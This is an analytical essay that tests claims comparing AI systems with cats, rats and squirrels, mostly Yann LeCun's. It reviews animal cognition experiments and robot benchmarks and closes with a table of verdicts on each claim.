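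A tester could make a narrower comparison by taking one kind of task, such as remembering which places are empty, building versions at several levels of difficulty, and checking whether rats and models find the same versions hard. If the order of difficulty matches, and separate controls have accounted for vision, movement and the interface, it is reasonable to compare how far each gets through the levels. If the order doesn't match, the same task makes different demands on a rat and a model, and the tester should report that instead of an average.

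## Judging the claims now being made about cats, rats and rodents

No published study seems to have given cats and a robot the same physical task at several levels of difficulty. People rank AI systems against cats and rats anyway, and LeCun has done so for years. MIT News lists an earlier MSNBC story with the line "A rat is smarter than Google", a view it credits to LeCun and the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum. The claim has hardly changed since then, despite enormous changes in AI. It may still be true, or too vague for any result to count against it.

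### Which animal, which ability and which AI

LeCun's choice of animal varies. At a conference in Paris in July 2026, he said that machines can't do what a ten-year-old can, "or even what a cat can do", according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. In a BBC News interview at about the same time, he compared machines with a rat.

Reports of LeCun's rat remark disagree about which AI he meant. Daily Observer's *Beyond ChatGPT* (2026) applies it to the most advanced AI systems in general. The Serbian newspaper Politika's *Зашто вештачка интелигенција не зна оно што зна свако дете* (2026) quotes him as saying that no robots come close to an ordinary rat in understanding the physical world. The direct quotation is probably the better guide, and its claim is much narrower because it covers robots and not chatbots. But LeCun criticises chatbots too. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown,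 Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him calling systems that manipulate language "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world".

He is more consistent about the abilities. In a 2025 talk quoted by Language Log, he asked for systems that learn how the world works from sensory input, have consistent memory, and can plan and reason. The central idea is a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from the present state and a possible action. A system with a good world model can simulate actions and pick a sequence that reaches its goal.

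LeCun also thinks current AI is poor at learning. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) says that a model learns "essentially nothing" after release, while children and animals keep adapting to what they meet. A typical model's weights do stay fixed after release, but the model can still use feedback and its own notes during a task, as Claude did in Bugaud's mazes. A tester therefore has to say whether this counts as learning.

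A testable version of LeCun's claim might be that current robots, including those controlled by language models, are worse than an ordinary cat or rat at predicting what their actions will do in unfamiliar surroundings and at using those predictions to plan.

LeCun makes some exceptions. Gamble's *AI for the Real World* reports that he believes in language models for coding and mathematics, where he thinks much of the reasoning consists of manipulating symbols. He also gives his own group's V-JEPA 2 some credit. When the researchers showed it videos of impossible events, such as a ball stopping in mid-air, its prediction error jumped. According to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), a summary of a talk in Davos, he called it the first model he had seen with "some level of common sense".

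A paper LeCun co-wrote makes it harder to read his remarks as an overall ranking. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that no intelligence is truly general, and that people seem general to themselves because they don't notice the tasks they can't do, such as echolocation. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, object that a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. If they are right, a cat is also a specialist, and a claim that AI is "below a cat" should name the ability being compared.

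One proposal is to replace generality with the speed at which a system adapts to new tasks. This would be a better basis for comparing AI systems with cats than a list of existing skills, but it has the same problem as Chollet's measure, because a cat and a robot start with different prior knowledge and experience.

### The forecast about language models

LeCun's forecast is a separate claim. When Gamble asked whether today's models would lead to human-level intelligence, LeCun answered "Absolutely no." He told Manyika that he does expect machines to match people in every domain eventually, but he thinks this will take a different method. His company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to develop that method, so he has a large stake in being right.

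Testing today's systems against cats can't settle the forecast. Language models could stall well short of people even if a robot run by one beat cats tomorrow, and later models might catch up even if every current robot lost.

He supports the forecast mainly by comparing how much data a child and a language model receive. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. The child's two eyes have roughly two million nerve fibres, each carrying about one byte per second, so the child has received about 10¹⁴ bytes through vision. A large language model is trained on about the same amount of data as text, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read.

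A rat has roughly 100,000 optic nerve fibres per eye. By the same calculation, a three-month-old rat that has been awake for half its life has received about 8 × 10¹¹ bytes, less than 1% of the language model's total. The amount of data therefore can't explain why a rat would understand the physical world better. LeCun can reply that video contains more about how objects behave than text does, or that evolution gave the rat a head start. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on the kind of data or the rat's starting point, and the byte count does little to support them.

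Another of his examples is a pen balanced on its tip. A toddler knows that it will fall but not which way, whereas a language model, according to the Daily Observer, would predict one specific outcome. This is a fair criticism of a system that has to predict every pixel of the next video frame, but a weaker one of language models, which can write that the direction is unpredictable. LeCun himself told Manyika that uncertainty is easy to represent in text because the number of possible next words is limited.

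### Failures that cats share

Most of LeCun's evidence about present abilities concerns things machines can't do. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives two of his examples, the absence of domestic robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere. In Seoul in October, he said that AI can prove theorems while robots still struggle with chores a ten-year-old can do without training (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*).

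These are comparisons with people. A cat can't drive a car or load a dishwasher either, so both the robot and the cat fail those tasks. To rank the robot lower, LeCun also has to argue that cats show the necessary understanding in other ways. He has said that "any house cat can plan very highly complex actions", as IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* reports. Thorndike's puzzle boxes showed that watching a cat at home isn't enough to tell planning from practice, though seeing one work out how to reach a high shelf can make LeCun's claim believable.

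### What experimenters have measured in cats

Psychologists use the term "physical cognition" for something fairly close to LeCun's notion of physical understanding. *In what sense are dogs special?* defines it as the ability to operate effectively on objects, generally ones no larger than the animal. Only a handful of studies have examined it in cats, according to *Feline Cognition and the Role of Nutrition*.

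Several of them test object permanence. *Object permanence in domestic cats (Felis catus) using violation-of-expectancy* describes six stages, based on how infants develop. At stage 4, an infant can find an object it saw someone hide. At stage 5, it can follow an object through successive hiding places. At stage 6, which infants reach at 18 to 24 months, it can find an object that someone moved while it was hidden, for example inside a container.

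Cats easily find an object they saw disappear, and according to earlier studies they reach stages 4 and 5. In most studies they fail tests of hidden movement, but they have passed versions designed to be more natural for them. The standard test uses the same kind of moving container that distracted dogs, so the cats' failures are weak evidence that they can't follow hidden movements.

String-pulling is a more direct test of whether an animal understands how objects affect each other. The animal sees food out of reach and has to pull a string to get it. Success with a single string is weak evidence of this understanding. *Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings in string-pulling tasks* explains that an animal may keep pulling because it sees the food come closer, or may just go for whatever is nearest. Experimenters therefore add a second string with no food on it,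 and sometimes cross the two so that the near end of the correct string is on the opposite side from the food.

Whitt and colleagues (2009), in *Domestic cats (Felis catus) do not show causal understanding in a string-pulling task*, gave these problems to 15 cats. All of them pulled a single string to get the food. None reliably chose the right string when two lay side by side. With crossed strings, one cat consistently chose the wrong one and the others did no better than chance.

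The cats solved the single-string version, so their failure with two strings evidently wasn't caused by a lack of interest in the food or an inability to make the movement. The sample is small but still informative, because if one in five cats like these could pass, the chance that all 15 would fail is only about 3.5% (0.8¹⁵). However, the cats may have failed because they lacked practice or found the strings hard to follow by eye.

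Cats are not unusual in this. *Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica) solve multiple-string problems* reports that full understanding of strings is rare among animals, and that researchers have suggested it only for ravens and some primates. The jays in that study seemed to rely on simple rules about where the food was.

A robot arm that reliably chose the correct one of two crossed strings would outperform Whitt's cats. That wouldn't show that the robot understood the physical world better than a cat, because someone could have programmed it to trace each string with a camera. But the experiment also can't justify confidence that cats are far ahead.

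Cats did better in *There's no ball without noise* (Takagi et al., 2016), which measured what they expected instead of what they could do. An experimenter shook a container in front of 30 cats and then turned it over. Sometimes the container rattled but nothing fell out, or it made no sound and an object fell out. The cats looked longer at these mismatches, as though they had worked out from the noise whether something was inside.

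LeCun's group used similar logic with V-JEPA 2, so this would be a good place to begin a real comparison. A tester could show cats and the model the same pairs of videos, one showing a possible event and the other an impossible one, and count how often each subject reacted more strongly to the impossible event. That would avoid converting seconds of looking into units of prediction error. Both tests would need controls, since a cat may look longer at anything unusual and a model may react to a sudden change in the picture.

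The cat's most impressive abilities probably involve its own body. McVea and Pearson (2006), in *Long-lasting memories of obstacles guide leg movements in the walking cat*, let cats step over an obstacle with their front legs, then stopped them with food and removed the obstacle from view. Even after ten minutes, the cats lifted their hind legs high when they walked on. This is good evidence that cats remember where an obstacle was relative to their body, but a robot could do the same by keeping a record of its surroundings. Choosing a route through an unfamiliar, cluttered room would be harder, and there seems to be very little controlled data on how well cats do that.

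### Rats and the effects of their own actions

Researchers have studied rats much more than cats, and one experiment tested for something close to LeCun's idea of a world model. In *Causal reasoning in rats*, Blaisdell and colleagues (2006) taught rats that a light led to a tone and, on other trials, that the same light led to food. Later, some rats heard the tone on its own, while others could produce it by pressing a lever.

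A rat that merely hears the tone might infer that the light has come on and that food is therefore likely, but a rat that has just caused the tone has no reason to expect food. As predicted, rats that caused the tone searched for food less often. A system that learned only that tones and food tend to go together would search equally in both cases, so the difference suggests that rats distinguish observing an event from causing it.

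In *"Causal reasoning" in rats: a reappraisal*, Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009) proposed a simpler explanation, that pressing the lever got in the way of searching for food. The original experiment partly addressed this. When the rats had learned that a different sound led directly to food, causing that sound themselves did not reduce their searching. But the two sides still disagree, so it would be risky to treat the result as an established standard a robot must meet.

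Dupoux and colleagues cite a study of rats' brains, Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), as an example of planning by mental simulation. Before a rat set off, brain cells that respond to particular places fired in brief sequences that traced a path towards a remembered goal. The researchers recorded from only four rats, and such sequences could accompany a decision without producing it.

These studies support LeCun's claim about rats more than the string-pulling experiment supports his claim about cats. But they only provide data on the animals, because no robot seems to have taken either test.

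### Robots in late 2026

Language models can now control robots, at least in simulation. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested several models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, and reported the results in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. If the episodes were independent, the 95% interval for its success rate would be about 51% to 70%.

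In the same month, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* reported a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts with 96% success. 정 (2026), in *마음AI, 로봇에 '미래 예측' 더해 성공률 경신…연내 인간 수준 도전*, reports that the Korean company Maum AI reached 67.42% on a different test, the RoboMME robot benchmark, and hopes to match people by the end of the year.

The humanoid test and the factory trial can't rank robots against animals, since no animal took part in either and neither used a task from animal research. Giving a cat the same tasks wouldn't help much. It has no hands and no motivation to handle car parts, so its failure would reveal nothing about its physical understanding. The percentages also depend on how hard the tasks are and on how much of the balancing and gripping other software handles, so a score of 96% on packing parts doesn't show that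 one robot is closer to a cat than another that scored 61% on ten different tasks.

The results do bear on some of LeCun's other statements. He told BBC News that language models are "largely hopeless for robotics". Astra's 61 successes are evidence against that, though they would be stronger evidence if the robot had been real. In Davos in January, he said that the impressive demonstrations by humanoid robots were "all precomputed" and that no company knew how to make the robots smart enough to be useful. The factory trial is some evidence of usefulness.

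His criticism of how robots handle unfamiliar situations is harder to answer. He points out that a ten-year-old can clear a table and fill a dishwasher on the first attempt, whereas a robot's success at a repeated factory job may depend on practice at that job. A test of his claim would count first attempts in new surroundings. To compare robots with cats, it could use ledges, gaps and moving targets, which suit a cat. It could also score the choice of route separately from the jump, so that a robot that slipped on a sensible route would lose marks for movement but not for planning.

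### Mathematical proof and overall inferiority

AI systems can prove theorems and write programs, which no cat or rat has ever done. "AI is below a cat" is therefore false if it means that a cat does at least as well at everything as AI systems taken as a group. No change of food, apparatus or training is likely to get a cat to produce a proof, and Macphail made the same point about dolphins and calculus. The fact that a proof requires language therefore doesn't excuse the cat's failure in the way that a lack of hunger would excuse a fish's.

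This doesn't make AI more general than a cat, since a cat would also fail to dominate a program that could only prove theorems. The example involves a different system from the one in the factory. If a claim about "AI" combines the best results of several machines, the comparison should be with the best results of several animals.

LeCun would probably accept most of this, since he makes an exception for mathematics and usually limits his claim to the physical world. His remarks seem to say that AI systems are inferior to animals in general mainly when a headline or short quotation leaves out those limits.

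### Sutton's squirrel

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, takes animals as the starting point for AI research. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and that language is a thin layer on top.

The argument has some force. A squirrel already pursues goals, learns from the results of its actions and finds its way through a changing world. People inherited many of the same abilities and acquired language late in their evolution. Goldfeder and colleagues describe a related observation, Moravec's paradox, that tasks people find easy, such as walking, are hard for computers, while chess is much easier.

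Whether a squirrel is "almost all the way" to human intelligence depends on how one measures the distance. It may well be in evolutionary time, but a small biological change could have had very large effects, and the difference in what the two species can achieve includes all of science. Language models also pose a problem for Sutton's view, because they can write proofs without anything like a squirrel's skill at moving through trees.

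Sutton can reply that language models get these abilities by imitating people. Dupoux and colleagues cite Silver and Sutton (2025) for the concern that such systems can't go beyond human knowledge because they don't interact with an environment. That concern is weaker for programs and proofs, because developers can check answers automatically and reward a model for correct ones that no person wrote. It remains reasonable for everyday physical tasks.

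Sutton is judging what researchers should study first, and his view doesn't imply that any particular AI system would score below a squirrel on a given test. It also doesn't depend on the old ladder of species, because we can learn about people from squirrels just because the two are related.

### Karpathy's ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, answered Sutton in a 2025 essay, *Animals vs Ghosts*. A zebra can run and follow its mother soon after birth, before it has had time to learn this by trial and error. Most of this ability comes from evolution. A language model gets its initial abilities by imitating text that people wrote, so Karpathy calls such models ghosts to distinguish them from animals.

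The zebra example is a good objection to the view that animals learn purely from experience. If Karpathy is also right about models, a language model's place in an overall ranking of animals would mean very little.

Researchers could still compare an AI system with an animal on a single task. Karpathy suggests that language models, which he calls ghosts, might be to animals what planes are to birds. One can measure whether a plane flies faster than a goose, but the plane's speed doesn't help predict whether it can land on a branch.

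### The embodied Turing test

In Turing's original test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), Zador and colleagues, including LeCun, propose a version in which researchers compare how an artificial animal and its living counterpart deal with the physical world. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees.

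The proposed test is meant to capture how animals engage with their surroundings, cope flexibly with new situations and use little energy. Researchers could use simulated animals as well as robots, and begin with species that have simpler nervous systems.

The proposal is fairer to animals than asking them to pack car parts, because each test comes from the species' own way of life. For the same reason, it can't rank species, or rank machines across species. A machine that passed as a beaver might fail the test for a squirrel. The proposal also doesn't settle what counts as passing. If an artificial squirrel has to be indistinguishable from a real one, jumping twice as far would count against it, but if it only has to cross the trees, it could pass by methods very unlike a squirrel's.

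Most progress so far has been in building the bodies. Aldarondo and colleagues (2024), in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, trained a neural network to move a realistic simulated rat so that it copied the recorded movements of real rats. The network's activity predicted activity in two movement-related regions of the rats' brains better than the details of the rats' movements did. The virtual rodent is therefore useful for studying how brains control movement. But because the researchers trained it to copy rats, its lifelike movement is not evidence that it can plan like a rat. No system seems to have passed a full version of the test for any mammal.

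A virtual rat could also help test LeCun's claim. It would have to find its way through new layouts without recorded movements to copy, and real rats would be tested on the same layouts in a laboratory. Their bodies would be much more closely matched than those of a cat and a humanoid.

### Verdicts on the main claims

"Unsupported" in this table means that the evidence doesn't establish the claim, which may still be true.

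| Claim | Evidence | Main confound or gap | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI is below a cat at everything | AI systems prove theorems and cats don't | "AI" combines many different systems | False |
| AI is less general than a cat | Robots fail at household chores | Cats fail at them too, and no agreed set of tasks covers both | Unsupported |
| Machines understand the physical world less well than cats | Cats find objects they saw someone hide, but 15 cats failed with two strings | Different bodies and no shared test | Unsupported, though plausible for moving around unfamiliar places |
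| Robots understand the physical world less well than rats | Rats seem to distinguish causing an event from observing it | Lever pressing may explain the result, and no robot took the test | Unsupported, with better animal evidence than for cats |
| Language models are "largely hopeless for robotics" | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 simulated episodes | Simulation, and an unknown share of the work done by other software | Doubtful |
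| Language models will never reach human-level intelligence | A child receives as many bytes through vision as a model does from text | The count ignores the kind of data and what evolution supplies | Undecided, and no test against animals can settle it |
| Language models match or beat rodents | Claude's 86.7% against 78.9% in *CheeseBench* | Visible goals, estimated animal scores and the best of three views | Unsupported |
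| Understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to human intelligence | Shared ancestry, and the difficulty of movement for machines | No agreed way to measure the distance | A reasonable bet about research, not a ranking |
| Language models are a different kind of thing from animals | They learn from human text, without an animal's evolution | Different origins can still produce similar abilities | Well supported, but it doesn't rule out comparisons on single tasks |
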